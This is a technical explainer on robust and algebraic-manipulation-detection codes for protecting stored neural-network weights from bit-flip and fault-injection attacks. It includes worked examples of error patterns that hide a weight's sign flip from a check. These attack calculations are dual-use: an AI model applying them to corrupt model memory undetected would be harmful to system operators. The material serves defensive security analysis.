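The largest Q(e) can't be lower than the average, so no systematic code can guarantee a masking probability below 2⁻ʳ. A code reaches that limit only if Q(e) is the same for every pattern that touches the data. The robust parity code reaches it with r = 1, since all six of its patterns that touch the data have Q(e) = 1/2. In *Puncturing, expurgating and expanding the q-ary BCH based robust codes*, Admaty, Litsyn and Keren call a robust code optimum if no other code of the same length and the same largest Q(e) has more codewords.

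### The quadratic code

The quadratic code extends robust parity from single bits to symbols of r bits. It splits the data into an even number of symbols, x₁ to x₂ₛ, and stores one check symbol:

w = x₁·x₂ ⊕ x₃·x₄ ⊕ … ⊕ x₂ₛ₋₁·x₂ₛ.

The multiplication takes place in the finite field GF(2ʳ), a system of arithmetic on r-bit strings in which addition is XOR and every nonzero string has a multiplicative inverse. If a is not zero, a·x = b therefore has exactly one solution x for every b. Ordinary multiplication that keeps only the lowest r bits does not have this property. With eight bits, for example, 128·x is zero for every even x.

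When r = 2, memory holds the 4-bit weight 5 from the earlier examples as 0101, so x₁ = 01 and x₂ = 01. In GF(4), 01 acts as the number one, and the products of the other two nonzero elements are 10·10 = 11, 10·11 = 01 and 11·11 = 10. The check symbol is therefore 01·01 = 01.

An attacker who flips the top bit changes x₁ to 11, and the weight becomes −3. The right check symbol is now 11·01 = 11, so the attacker also has to flip the first check bit. For other weights, the same top-bit flip needs different check-bit flips. The check symbol changes by 10·x₂, which depends on the last two bits of the weight:

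| Last two bits of the weight | Check-bit flips that hide a top-bit flip |
|---|---|
| 00 | none |
| 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 01 |

Each answer is right for four of the 16 possible weights, so an attacker who does not know the weight succeeds one time in four, whichever answer they choose. Under the Hamming code in the previous section, a single pattern reversed the top bit of every weight.

To get the general result, write e₁ to e₂ₛ for the flips in the data symbols and v for the flips in the check symbol. The check misses the error if the changed data match the changed check symbol:

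(x₁ ⊕ e₁)·(x₂ ⊕ e₂) ⊕ (x₃ ⊕ e₃)·(x₄ ⊕ e₄) ⊕ … = x₁·x₂ ⊕ x₃·x₄ ⊕ … ⊕ v.

Karpovsky calls this the error masking equation. Q(e) is the share of data strings that solve it. The first product expands to x₁·x₂ ⊕ e₁·x₂ ⊕ e₂·x₁ ⊕ e₁·e₂, and the others expand in the same way. The products of two data symbols appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

e₁·x₂ ⊕ e₂·x₁ ⊕ e₃·x₄ ⊕ e₄·x₃ ⊕ … = e₁·e₂ ⊕ e₃·e₄ ⊕ … ⊕ v.

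The attacker has fixed every e and v, so the only unknowns are the data symbols.

If the attacker flipped only check bits, every e is zero and v is nonzero. The equation becomes 0 = v, which has no solution, so the check always detects the error.

Otherwise at least one e is nonzero, say e₁. Once every data symbol except x₂ is fixed, the equation becomes e₁·x₂ = b for some known b, and exactly one of the 2ʳ values of x₂ satisfies it. This holds for every choice of the other symbols, so the error goes undetected for one data string in 2ʳ. Q(e) is therefore 2⁻ʳ for every error pattern that changes the data, which is the limit from the averaging argument.

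With r = 8, each error has one chance in 256 (0.39%) of going unnoticed. An 8-bit weight is then one symbol, and a word of eight weights needs four multiplications and one check byte, the same storage as SEC-DED. With r = 32, the chance falls to one in 4.3 billion. The bound does not depend on the amount of data, so one 32-bit check symbol can cover 4,096 weights and add only 0.1% to storage. However, the hardware must then read the whole block and do 512 multiplications for every check.

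An attack that has to change several separately checked words must escape detection in every one, with this chance each time. If the 13 flips that ruined ResNet-18 were in 13 different words with r = 8, and the data in those words were random and independent, the probability that all of them would go unnoticed would be about 5 × 10⁻³². An attack that needs only one flip would still have a 1 in 256 chance of going unnoticed.

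Checking the same word again does not improve those odds, because weights don't change while the model is in use and a second check repeats the same calculation. Engineers designed these codes for cipher circuits, which process new data on every run, so checks there will eventually detect a fault that persists.

### Cubic and punctured cubic codes

The quadratic code needs an even number of r-bit symbols. Karpovsky's lecture also covers the case r = k, where there are as many check bits as data bits. The data then form a single symbol x in GF(2ᵏ), and the check symbol is x³.

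Squaring would be simpler, but it doesn't work. In XOR arithmetic the two cross terms of (x ⊕ a)² cancel, so (x ⊕ a)² = x² ⊕ a², and the code is linear. With cubes, an error that changes the data by a and the check symbol by v goes unnoticed if (x ⊕ a)³ = x³ ⊕ v, which simplifies to

a·x² ⊕ a²·x ⊕ a³ ⊕ v = 0.

For nonzero a, this is a quadratic equation in x with at most two solutions, so Q(e) is at most 2/2ᵏ, or 2¹⁻ʳ. No binary code with r = k can do better, because the codewords for which e goes undetected come in pairs. If e turns c into another codeword, it also turns that codeword back into c.

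The cubic code uses as much memory as a second copy of the data. An attacker can defeat a second copy by flipping the same bits in both places, but with 32 data bits and a cubic check, any pattern of flipped bits has at most a one in 2.1 billion chance of going undetected. Doubling the memory is a large overhead for billions of weights, so the shorter versions of the code are more relevant here.

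One way to shorten the check symbol is to compress the data before cubing. A linear map P reduces the k data bits to r bits, and the check symbol is (Px)³, computed in GF(2ʳ). The code is only partially robust because the check never detects changes that P maps to zero, which form the code's kernel. In Karpovsky's example, with k = 32 and r = 6, the kernel has 2²⁶ patterns, compared with 2³² for a linear code, and the check misses any other pattern at most 3% of the time. Taubin and Karpovsky proved that any linear code with no more check bits than data bits can be modified to leave a kernel of 2ᵏ⁻ʳ patterns. This reduces the kernel's share of all possible patterns from 2⁻ʳ to 2⁻²ʳ. *Robust protection against fault-injection attacks on smart cards* (2004) reports the 2⁻²ʳ figure for its cubic codes.

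That reduction does little to stop an attacker who can choose the pattern. In the 32-bit example, 67 million patterns are still certain to go undetected, and they are easy to find. If P works by XORing groups of bits together, flipping two bits in the same group leaves the compressed data unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to change the check bits.

A punctured cubic code avoids the problem by computing x³ over all k data bits and then storing only r bits of the result. *Punctured Karpovsky-Taubin binary robust error detecting codes for cryptographic devices* studies codes of this kind. A given change to the r stored bits can come from 2ᵏ⁻ʳ different changes to the full cube, and for each of these the quadratic equation has at most two solutions. The error therefore goes undetected for at most 2 × 2ᵏ⁻ʳ of the 2ᵏ data strings, so Q(e) is again at most 2¹⁻ʳ. With eight check bits that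 is one in 128, twice the figure for the quadratic code.

According to *Robust generalized punctured cubic codes* (2014), choosing the right bits to keep can sometimes lower the largest Q(e) to its lower limit or increase the code's minimum distance, but the hardware has to multiply in a field as large as the data word. Gay and colleagues also mention Compact Protection Codes, a later family of robust codes that exists for any word length and takes little hardware to implement.

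| Check | Sizes | Largest Q(e) | Nonzero patterns never detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | any | 1 | 2ᵏ − 1 |
| Quadratic | k a multiple of 2r | 2⁻ʳ | 0 |
| Cubic | r = k | 2¹⁻ʳ | 0 |
| Compressed, then cubed | r < k | 1 (at most 2¹⁻ʳ outside the kernel) | 2ᵏ⁻ʳ − 1 |
| Cubed, then punctured | 1 < r ≤ k | at most 2¹⁻ʳ | 0 |

### Codes that also handle small errors

Unlike SEC-DED, the quadratic code can miss a single flip. If a fault changes only x₁, the error masking equation reduces to e₁·x₂ = 0, so the check misses the fault whenever x₂ is zero. With 8-bit weights as symbols, any change to one weight goes undetected if the weight it is multiplied by in the check is zero. The figure of one in 256 assumes that zero is no more common than any other value.

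Karpovsky's lecture defines a minimum-distance robust code as one that always detects errors of fewer than d flips and has a Q(e) far below 1 for all others. Adding one parity bit over the whole codeword is enough to reach d = 2. Any odd number of flips then makes the parity wrong and triggers an alarm, and no other pattern becomes harder to detect. *A Comment on the Karpovsky–Taubin Code* (2011) modifies the cubic code so that it detects or corrects every single-bit error.

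Most proposals for memory chips use a construction that Vasil'ev published in 1962. It starts from a Hamming code of length s and a nonlinear function f that outputs one bit. For any string u of s bits and any codeword h of the Hamming code, the stored word is

(u ⊕ h, parity(u) ⊕ f(h), u).

If f were always zero, this would be an ordinary Hamming code of length 2s + 1. With any other f, the distance is still three, so the hardware can correct any single-bit flip. An attacker who changes u but not h leaves f(h) unchanged, and those 2ˢ patterns (counting the zero pattern) form the kernel. When an attacker changes h, the effect on f(h) depends on the data. But f(h) is a single bit, so an attacker who guesses the more likely outcome is right at least half the time.

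*Replacing linear Hamming codes by robust nonlinear codes* (Kulikowski, Wang and Karpovsky, 2009) proposes an extended version for memory, with a minimum distance of four. This version has fewer undetectable and miscorrected errors than a linear SEC-DED code of the same size. *On the Mollard code as a partially robust code* (Kovalevskaya, 2016) gives a formula for the size of the Mollard code's kernel. For a 72-bit word with 64 data bits, the kernel has 2⁷ patterns, compared with 2⁶⁴ for a linear code.

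At this size, u has seven bits. Changing one of them takes four flips: the bit itself, its copy in the first part of the word, the middle bit and the overall parity bit. Changing two also takes four flips, two in each part. So 28 four-flip patterns always go undetected, compared with 8,408 for the Haswell code in the previous section. A designer could use those seven places for the lowest bits of weights, where a change does little harm.

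The code is still far from robust. Nearly all the errors it used to miss every time are now missed half the time, so an attacker can alter the other data bits with about an even chance of success. This improvement helps more with accidents than with attacks. Karpovsky, Wang and Kulikowski (2010), in *Design of Memories with Concurrent Error Detection and Correction*, base their argument on reliability, because they are concerned with memory technology in which multi-bit errors are likely and hard to predict.

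Kovalevskaya studies a generalization by Mollard whose kernel can be even smaller. In the comparison with the Vasil'ev code, however, the number of codewords falls by the same factor as the number of undetectable patterns, so better protection means storing less data.

Rabii and Keren published a fully robust code that can correct errors, a year after Kovalevskaya wrote that fully robust codes could not. Their code applies a nonlinear function f to every data symbol xᵢ and computes each check symbol as a sum of terms aᵢⱼ·f(xᵢ), where the constants aᵢⱼ come from the check equations of an ordinary linear code. For symbols with an odd number of bits, f(x) = x³ and Q(e) is at most 2/q, where q is the number of possible symbol values. For symbols with an even number of bits, Gay and colleagues use the inverse 1/x (with zero mapped to zero), and the bound is 4/q.

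This bound depends on the symbol size, not the number of check bits. An attacker who changes one data symbol only has to guess how f(x) changes, and that guess determines the flips in every check symbol. With 4-bit symbols, the best guess is right for four of the 16 possible values, which gives a 25% chance of success. Extra check symbols force the attacker to flip more bits but don't lower that chance. With 8-bit symbols, the chance would be at most 1.6%.

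### Fault-injection tests on cipher circuits

Most tests of robust codes so far have used cipher circuits, where an attacker who disturbs the chip during encryption can often work out the key from the wrong outputs. *Robust protection against fault-injection attacks on smart cards* points out that the data in such a circuit depend on the secret key, so the attacker does not know them. Published weights do not depend on a secret key. *Design of Cryptographic Devices Resilient to Fault Injection Attacks* (Akdemir, Wang and colleagues, 2012) extends the use of robust codes to control logic and elliptic-curve circuits.

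An early simulation showed that the checking circuit can be the weak point. In *Differential Fault Analysis Attack Resistant Architectures for the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Karpovsky, Kulikowski and Taubin protected one round of the AES cipher with a 32-bit cubic check that compressed the data before cubing it. When they made random gates fail, the check missed about 0.1% of the faults, far more than expected from 32 check bits, and the rate hardly improved as more gates failed. The simulated faults also hit the checker, which made up about a quarter of the protected round and was itself unprotected. When the team assumed a fault-free checker, the miss rate dropped quickly. The protection added more than 150% to the gate count, mostly for the cubing circuits, while a mixed design in the same paper added 35%.

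Later teams used real hardware. In *Protecting cryptographic hardware against malicious attacks by nonlinear robust codes*, Tomashevich, Neumeier and colleagues (2014) used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, to inject faults into a lightweight cipher. They tested robust and linear codes against both random faults and deliberate attacks. The tests were the first to include a punctured cubic code on a real cipher circuit. Robust codes with a certain number of check bits detected attacks better than their linear counterparts and performed more predictably.

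Gay and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2020 with the Rabii–Keren code and 4-bit symbols. They built four ciphers on an FPGA: AES, a scaled-down AES, LED-64 and PRESENT. During encryption they briefly switched the chip to a clock that was too fast, so that some signals did not arrive in time. They recorded a million wrong outputs for each design, and the decoder tried to correct errors that looked like a single wrong symbol:

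| Circuit | Check bits | Undetected | Wrongly "corrected" | Properly corrected | Flagged as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small AES | 12 | 0.018% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 87.4% |
| Small AES | 28 | 0 | 0.0001% | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| AES | 12 | 0.024% | 13.2% | 0.003% | 86.7% |
| AES | 56 | 0 | 0.001% | 0.003% | 99.996% |
| LED-64 | 12 | 0.023% | 7.3% | 0.002% | 92.7% |
| LED-64 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0.002% | 99.998% |
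| PRESENT | 12 | 0.023% | 7.3% | 0 | 92.7% |
| PRESENT | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With 12 check bits, the robust code missed close to 2⁻¹², or 0.024%, of faults, which is the average that any code of that size must have. A linear BCH code with the same number of check bits did equally well. Out of a million random faults on each cipher, the linear code missed between 176 and 239, and the robust code missed between 179 and 239.

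These results are good evidence that the circuits work, but they can't show that a robust code stops attackers, because a clock glitch doesn't let an attacker choose the error pattern. The glitches typically flipped about a quarter of the output bits, a far larger share than a bit-flip attack on a model does. Gay and colleagues say the robust code's advantage is in the worst case, when an attacker picks a pattern that the linear code always misses. This robust code can still miss an attacker's pattern up to a quarter of the time, even in the designs that missed no errors in a million trials.

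With 12 check bits, wrong corrections were hundreds of times more common than undetected errors. A memory for weights would avoid wrong corrections if it detected errors without correcting them. Gay and colleagues instead added a second robust code to check the decoder's output. In most designs with four more check bits, this code missed about 6% of the errors that the decoder had overlooked or wrongly corrected, close to the expected one in 16. With 16 more bits, at most two events per million went unrecognized.

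They also compared the size of the circuits, measured in the FPGA's logic blocks. The figures for the two codes are for the versions with 12 check bits:

| Circuit | Unprotected | Linear code | Robust code | Three copies with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small AES | 37 | 169 | 202 | 108 |
| AES | 173 | 392 | 388 | 421 |
| LED-64 | 39 | 213 | 221 | 133 |
| PRESENT | 23 | 148 | 165 | 57 |

The protected circuits are two to seven times as large as the unprotected ciphers, but most of the increase comes from the linear code. Replacing it with the robust code added at most 24% in any design. For the small ciphers, keeping three copies and taking a majority vote uses less space, but the vote will accept an error that an attacker can make in every copy.

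The ratios are worse than they would be for stored weights, because a small cipher is a tiny circuit. One checker in a memory controller can check every word that passes through the controller, so the circuit does not grow with the model. A quadratic check on a 64-bit word with r = 8 needs four 8-bit multipliers and some XOR gates. A memory that only detects errors needs no correction logic.

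## Does the guarantee survive if the attacker knows the weights?

The guarantee does not survive if the attacker knows the weights, because the bound on the masking probability Q(e) assumes that the attacker cannot predict what is in memory. *Error Detection Techniques Against Strong Adversaries* (Akdemir, 2010) states this assumption as a condition of the proofs, which require all codewords to be equally likely to appear. That is reasonable for a cipher circuit, where the data depend on a secret key and change with every run.

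A deployed model's weights don't change, and an open-weight model's weights are public. Private weights are harder to predict, but some values are much more common than others. Trained weights cluster near zero, and engineers often save computation by pruning a model, or setting its least important weights to exactly zero.

### Two weights and one check symbol

The smallest quadratic code for 8-bit weights stores two weights, x₁ and x₂, and the check symbol x₁·x₂, multiplied in GF(256). Suppose an attacker changes x₁ by a nonzero pattern e₁ and the check symbol by e_y. The check misses the change if

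(x₁ ⊕ e₁)·x₂ = x₁·x₂ ⊕ e_y, which simplifies to e₁·x₂ = e_y.

This is the error masking equation with only one weight changed. The attacked weight no longer appears in it, so whether the attacker succeeds depends on its partner x₂. If all 256 values of x₂ are equally likely, the attacker succeeds one time in 256.

An attacker who doesn't change the check symbol succeeds whenever x₂ is zero. If half of a model's weights are pruned to zero and the zeros are stored like any other weight, this happens half the time. The attacker needs to flip only one bit and doesn't have to know any particular weight.

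An attacker who knows x₂ can calculate e_y = e₁·x₂ and is never caught. Take x₁ = 43 from the first section, where flipping the top bit produced −85. The table uses the version of GF(256) in the AES cipher:

| Partner weight x₂ | Check-bit flips that hide the top-bit flip | Total flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 10000000 | 2 |
| 2 | 00011011 | 5 |
| 3 | 10011011 | 6 |
| −1 | 01100101 | 5 |

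With x₂ = 2, the check symbol was 01010110. The four check-bit flips change it to 01001101, which is the correct symbol for the weights −85 and 2.

### Any codeword can become any other

The same attack works on every code that computes its check bits from the data by a fixed public rule. An attacker who knows the stored codeword c picks any other codeword c′ and uses the error pattern e = c ⊕ c′. Memory then holds

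c ⊕ (c ⊕ c′) = c′,

which is valid. More check bits or a more complicated function make no difference to this argument, though they may increase the number of flips.

Carlet, Levina and Taranov (2017) distinguish weak attacks from strong ones in *Algebraic manipulation detection codes with perfect nonlinear functions under non-uniform distribution*. In a weak attack, the data are random from the attacker's point of view. In a strong attack, the attacker knows or even chooses the data. They conclude that robust codes do not protect against strong attacks.

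For a known codeword c, the code either always detects a given error pattern or always misses it. It misses the patterns c ⊕ c′, where c′ is any other codeword, so there are 2ᵏ − 1 undetectable patterns, the same number as for a linear code of the same size. With the linear code, these patterns are the same for every word in memory, but with the robust code they depend on the stored word. To find the right pattern, an attacker only has to encode the altered weights and XOR the result with the original codeword.

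If the attacker knows the weights, additive tampering is as powerful as overwriting. The attacker can choose new contents for the memory and flip the bits that differ, provided all of those bits can be flipped.

Storing the check symbol where the attacker can't reach it, such as in memory on the processor chip, doesn't solve the problem either, because the attacker can change the data without changing the correct check symbol. In the example with x₁ = 43 and x₂ = 2, changing x₁ to −85 and x₂ to 118 gives the same product, 01010110. The change from 2 to 118 is conspicuous, but a longer block of weights allows smaller compensating changes. Flipping the lowest bit of one weight XORs the check symbol with the value of that weight's partner in the product. If eight of those partners are linearly independent, the attacker can produce any required 8-bit value by XORing some of them together. The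 attacker can therefore hide a sign flip by changing at most eight other weights by one step each.

### Partial knowledge

Someone attacking a privately fine-tuned model may know the public model it came from. If fine-tuning left 90% of the stored 8-bit values unchanged, the attacker can calculate each check-bit pattern from the partner weight's public value and be right about 90% of the time. Thirteen flips in 13 separate words would all go unnoticed about a quarter of the time, compared with a chance of about 5 × 10⁻³² when all data values are equally likely and there are eight check bits.

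*A comment on information leakage from robust code-based checkers detecting fault attacks* (Keren and Polian, 2019) gives a general bound. If the data were originally uniform and the attacker has since learned ν bits of them, the chance of an undetected error is at most 2^ν times the largest Q(e). With eight check bits, the bound reaches one, and so guarantees nothing, once the attacker knows eight bits of the data. In the two-weight example, those eight bits can be the partner weight, and the attacker then does succeed every time.

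Keren and Polian don't think this is a practical danger for ciphers. They consider an attacker who has learned part of the key and wants to attack a later round of encryption. They estimate that finding a good error pattern would take at least as much work as trying every value of the remaining key bits. Model weights don't have this protection, because the bits the attacker knows are stored in memory unchanged, so the attacker can compute the pattern with one multiplication.

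### Weights that are secret but uneven

When some codewords are more common than others, Q(e) has to weight each one by its probability. An attacker who knows only how often each value occurs will choose an error pattern that goes undetected on the common ones.

For the quadratic code this has a simple consequence if the data symbols are independent and follow the same distribution. Once all the other symbols are fixed, the error masking equation has only one solution for the last one. An attacker therefore can't do better than guess the most common value, and by changing a single symbol can do exactly that well. The largest Q(e) is the frequency of the most common symbol. With eight check bits a symbol is one weight, and with 32 it is four weights:

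| Distribution of the weights | Largest Q(e), 8 check bits | Largest Q(e), 32 check bits |
|---|---|---|
| all values equally likely | 1 in 256 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| bell curve | 1 in 64 | 1 in 16 million |
| half of the weights zero | 1 in 2 | 1 in 16 |

For the bell curve, the largest weight in the layer is assumed to be five standard deviations from zero. A layer with a few extreme weights would do worse, because the rest would share fewer of the 256 values. In a pruned model, the zeros may also be clustered, which would make the last figure worse than one in 16.

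Akdemir found the same problem in the control logic of cipher chips. A controller uses only a few states, though the register that holds the current state may have room for billions of values. In Akdemir's example, the controller has seven states and spends most of its time alternating between two of them, "multiply" and "square". An attacker who sees this can pick an error pattern that the robust code always misses for one of those two states. A published weight is even easier to attack because it has only one value, which the attacker already knows.

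Carlet and colleagues calculated how much uneven data weaken the two-symbol code from the example above. In their smallest case, each symbol has two bits, so there are 16 possible data strings, and the largest Q(e) for uniform data is 0.25. They then made two strings occur 25% of the time each, two others 15%, two others 5% and the other ten 1%. They reported that the largest Q(e) rose to 0.52, which appears too low for the distribution they describe. Strings 8 to 11 all begin with the same symbol, so a single error pattern goes undetected for all four, and their probabilities add up to 0.70.

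With 4-bit symbols, the result depended heavily on the nonlinear function. In one test, 30 of the 256 data strings shared 90% of the probability. For the product x·y, the largest Q(e) was 0.48, because one error pattern goes unnoticed for 16 of the 30 common strings. When Carlet and colleagues multiplied x by the inverse of y instead, no pattern went unnoticed for more than about six of them, and the largest Q(e) was 0.18. Uniform data would give 0.0625 for both functions. With 3-bit symbols, however, the inverse did worse than the product on one distribution (0.62 against 0.42), so designers have to test a function against the data they expect.

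### Remedies for uneven data

*Robustness of Security-Oriented Binary Codes Under Non-Uniform Distribution of Codewords* (2013) analyses the worst case and proposes a relatively low-overhead way to avoid it. Carlet and colleagues describe the method as a Gray mapping, which relabels the data strings. This can separate the common strings so that no single error pattern goes undetected on many of them.

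*Relations between the entropy of a source and the error masking probability* (2015) derives a method for choosing a code's structure and proportion of check bits to reach a required masking probability. The derivation starts from the entropy of the data, which measures in bits how unpredictable they are.

*Jamming resistant encoding for non-uniformly distributed information* introduces "Level-Out" encoding for data in which some words are more common than others. The encoding had an advantage in simulations with an attacker who knows how often each word and codeword occurs, and in simulations with one who also uses earlier data to predict what comes next.

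These methods could be useful for private weights, but none of them can make the largest Q(e) lower than the combined probability of the two most common codewords, because the pattern c ⊕ c′ goes undetected for both c and c′. In the small example from Carlet and colleagues, that combined probability is already 0.50.

For a word of eight weights, this limit can be much lower than what the quadratic code achieves. If each weight has an independent 50% chance of being zero, a word of eight zeros has a probability of one in 256. A better code with eight check bits could in principle reduce the attacker's chance from 50% to near 1%. If the weights are public, the attacker knows the codeword with certainty, and relabelling by a fixed public rule can't change that. Both Akdemir and Carlet and colleagues suggest adding random values to the encoding, so that knowing the data no longer reveals the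 codeword.

### Learning from alarms

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can try to learn about them by injecting errors and seeing whether the checker raises an alarm. An alarm rules out all the weight values for which the check would have missed the error, and no alarm rules out the rest.

Keren and Polian give an example of a 12-bit cipher with two check bits. The attacker injects an error that the check misses for a quarter of the 4,096 possible keys. If there is no alarm, 1,024 keys remain possible and the attacker has learned two bits of information about the key. If there is an alarm, 3,072 keys remain and the attacker has learned about 0.4 bits.

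Larger codes give away much less per attempt. For a key of k bits, Keren and Polian prove that one injected fault reveals on average

k·Q(e) − (1 − Q(e))·log₂(1 − Q(e)) bits.

The first term covers the rare fault that goes undetected. Keren and Polian assume that the attacker can then see the faulty result and recover all k bits of the key from it. The second term is what the attacker learns from an alarm. With a 64-bit key and eight check bits, the total is 0.256 bits per fault. Learning about four bits of the key would take 16 faults, and the chance that none of them would trigger an alarm is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. With 16 check bits, the total falls to 0.001 bits per fault. Keren and Polian conclude that the device will detect the attack long before the attacker has learned anything significant.

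They also considered hiding the alarm by making the circuit output a random codeword when it detects an error. This lowers the leakage only from 0.256 to 0.248 bits.

Someone attacking stored weights may see only whether there was an alarm, for example because the machine pauses to fetch a clean copy. By the same reasoning, each attempt on uniform data with eight check bits then reveals about 0.04 bits on average. But the reassuring conclusion for ciphers depends on what happens after the alarm. Keren and Polian suggest changing the key, which makes everything the attacker has learned useless. Akdemir assumes that the device shuts down or resets its secret, so the attacker gets only one try. A machine that replaces a corrupted weight with a clean copy restores the same bits, so the attacker can try again using what they have already learned.

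In the two-weight example, an attacker who wants to change x₁ can try the 256 possible values of e_y one after another. If x₂ is equally likely to have any value, the attacker triggers about 128 alarms on average before finding the right one. If x₂ follows the bell curve in the table above, an attacker who tries the most common values first triggers only about 40. If half of the weights are zero, the first attempt works half the time. With 32 check bits and uniform data, the average is about two billion alarms, which any operator should notice.

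For private weights, the response to alarms therefore matters as much as the code. An attacker's chance of success within m attempts is at most m times the largest Q(e). If the machine shuts down after five alarms, an attacker facing uniform data and eight check bits has about a 2% chance of getting a change through. If the weights are published, an attacker can find an undetected change without trial and error.

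### Extra flips raise the cost

An attacker who knows the right error pattern may still be unable to produce it. Most of the calculations so far let the attacker flip any bit, but a Rowhammer attacker depends on where the weak cells are, and each check bit that must also flip makes the attack harder.

On an A6000 graphics card, Lin and colleagues found that about one bit in 75,000 could flip. A gigabyte contains 134 million 64-bit words. If these weak cells are scattered independently, about 1,800 of those words will have one at a particular sign bit. If the attack also needs a particular check bit to flip, only about one word in 42 gigabytes will have weak cells in both positions. Requiring a third bit reduces this to about one word in three million gigabytes. The odds are better for an attacker who has many useful targets or whose memory has clusters of weak cells, but each extra flip clearly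 makes the attack much harder.

Velčický and colleagues designed DeepNcode to protect weights from an attacker who can flip any chosen bit of the stored data. They encode each weight so that harmful changes need many flips. In their example, turning a 4-bit weight from 5 into −3 takes seven flips instead of one. In the attacks they tested, the number of flips needed for success rose by a factor of up to 7.6 for 4-bit models and up to 12.4 for 8-bit models. The encoding needs extra memory equal to at least 50% of the model's size. They argue that even a more efficient attack would need several times as many flips as it would without the encoding, because the code's properties don't depend on how the attacker chooses the bits.

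That guarantee concerns the number of flips, not the chance of detection. Its protection depends on how hard each flip is, which can change quickly, as it did when the number of known weak cells on the A6000 rose 7,000-fold. Malicious software that can write to memory directly can flip seven bits as easily as one.

Robust codes also don't raise the number of flips an attacker needs by much. If x₂ is equally likely to have any value, hiding a sign flip under the two-weight code takes an average of five flips in total, four of them in the check bits. The Haswell memory code needed four in total for most data bits. An attacker who knows the weights can also beat the average by looking for weights that need fewer flips, such as those whose partner is 0 or 1.

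The quadratic code has a minimum distance of one, so a designer who relies on a limit on the number of flips would do better with a linear code that has a large minimum distance. That distance applies to every word.

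## Can hidden randomness restore the guarantee?

Random bits in the encoding can restore the guarantee even for published weights, as long as the attacker can't read those bits and can only add errors to the memory.

In the two-weight example, an attacker who wanted to change one weight only had to know its partner in the product. The machine can remove that advantage by replacing the partner with a byte that it draws at random when it loads the model. Call the weight s and the random byte x. Memory then holds

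(s, x, s·x),

with the multiplication in GF(256) as before. Suppose an attacker changes these three bytes by the patterns a, b and v, where a is not zero. The check misses the change if

(s ⊕ a)·(x ⊕ b) = s·x ⊕ v, which simplifies to a·x = v ⊕ b·(s ⊕ a).

An attacker who knows the weight knows everything in this equation except x. Exactly one of the 256 values of x satisfies it, so the attack succeeds one time in 256. This holds even if some weight values are more common than others, because only x has to be random.

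*Detection of Algebraic Manipulation with Applications to Robust Secret Sharing* (Cramer, Dodis and colleagues, 2008) traces this code to a scheme by Cabello, Padró and Sáez for dividing a secret among several people. The code triples the memory needed, because x and the check symbol are each as long as the data. Cramer and colleagues called such codes algebraic manipulation detection (AMD) codes, and found a version that can protect a megabyte with 128 extra bits.

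### Weak and strong security

The 2008 paper starts from an abstract storage device, which for computer memory holds a string of n bits. The attacker can't read the string but can XOR any error pattern e onto it. The attacker must choose e using only what they knew beforehand, which may include all of the data.

An AMD code has an encoder E, which uses random bits, and a decoder D, which either returns data or raises an alarm. The code is secure with error probability δ if, for every data string s and every error pattern e,

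Pr[D(E(s) ⊕ e) is neither s nor an alarm] ≤ δ.

The probability is over the random bits in the encoding. An error that leaves the decoded data unchanged doesn't count as a failure, because the model still gets the right weights.

This is strong security, and it holds for any data the attacker may know or choose. Under weak security, the same bound is guaranteed only if the data are uniformly random. Robust codes are weakly secure, and such codes don't need random bits of their own. Cramer and colleagues find δ for a weakly secure code by counting how often each difference c ⊕ c′ occurs between two of its codewords. The masking probability Q(e) comes from the same count, so δ is the largest Q(e).

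No deterministic code can be strongly secure, because an attacker who knows the data also knows the codeword.

In *Optimal Algebraic Manipulation Detection Codes in the Constant-Error Model*, Cramer, Padró and Xing (2014) describe AMD codes as authentication without a key, against an attacker who is "oblivious" and "algebraic". An oblivious attacker chooses the error without seeing the stored string, and an algebraic attacker can only add that error to the string. The guarantee applies to model memory only if the attacker is limited in both ways.

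### The polynomial code

The efficient version splits the data into d symbols, s₁ to s_d, from a field with q elements, and draws one random symbol x from the same field. The check symbol is

f(x, s) = x^(d+2) ⊕ s₁·x ⊕ s₂·x² ⊕ … ⊕ s_d·x^d.

Memory holds the data s, along with x and f(x, s). Cramer and colleagues prove that the check misses any change to the data with probability at most (d + 1)/q, provided d + 2 is not a multiple of the field's characteristic, which is the number of ones that add up to zero. In XOR arithmetic the characteristic is 2, so d must be odd.

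With a single 8-bit weight, d = 1 and the check symbol is x³ ⊕ s·x. An attacker again changes the weight, the random byte and the check symbol by a, b and v. The check misses this if

(x ⊕ b)³ ⊕ (s ⊕ a)·(x ⊕ b) = x³ ⊕ s·x ⊕ v.

Expanding both sides and cancelling x³ and s·x leaves

b·x² ⊕ (b² ⊕ a)·x ⊕ (b³ ⊕ s·b ⊕ a·b ⊕ v) = 0.

If b is zero, this becomes a·x = v, which has one solution. If b is not zero, it is a quadratic equation in x and has at most two solutions. So the change goes undetected for at most two of the 256 possible random bytes, a chance of at most 2/256, or 0.78%.

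An attacker can reach that limit. To turn the weight 43 into −85, the attacker flips the top bit of the weight (a = 10000000) and the lowest bit of x (b = 00000001), and changes the check symbol by v = 10101010. This makes the constant term zero, so the equation becomes x² ⊕ 10000001·x = 0. Its solutions are x = 00000000 and x = 10000001. For the other 254 values of x, the check raises an alarm.

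The general proof also counts roots. Suppose the attacker changes the data from s to s′, x to x ⊕ b and the check symbol by v. The check misses the change if

f(x ⊕ b, s′) = f(x, s) ⊕ v.

The highest power, x^(d+2), appears on both sides and cancels, leaving a polynomial in x of degree at most d + 1. Unless all its coefficients are zero, it has at most d + 1 roots, so at most d + 1 of the q values of x help the attacker.

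An attacker wants to make all the coefficients zero. If b = 0, the coefficients of x to x^d are the differences between the old and new data symbols, and at least one is nonzero because the data changed. If b is nonzero, the coefficient of x^(d+1) is (d + 2)·b, which equals b when d is odd. The formula skips the power d + 1 so that the attacker can't use the data symbols, which multiply only the powers up to x^d, to cancel this term.

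If d = 4, which violates the condition on d, adding b to x changes x⁶ by b²·x⁴ ⊕ b⁴·x² ⊕ b⁶. An attacker who knows the weights can cancel the x⁴ and x² terms by changing the data symbols to match, so the attack works for every x. A designer with an even number of symbols can avoid this by adding one that is always zero and so takes up no memory.

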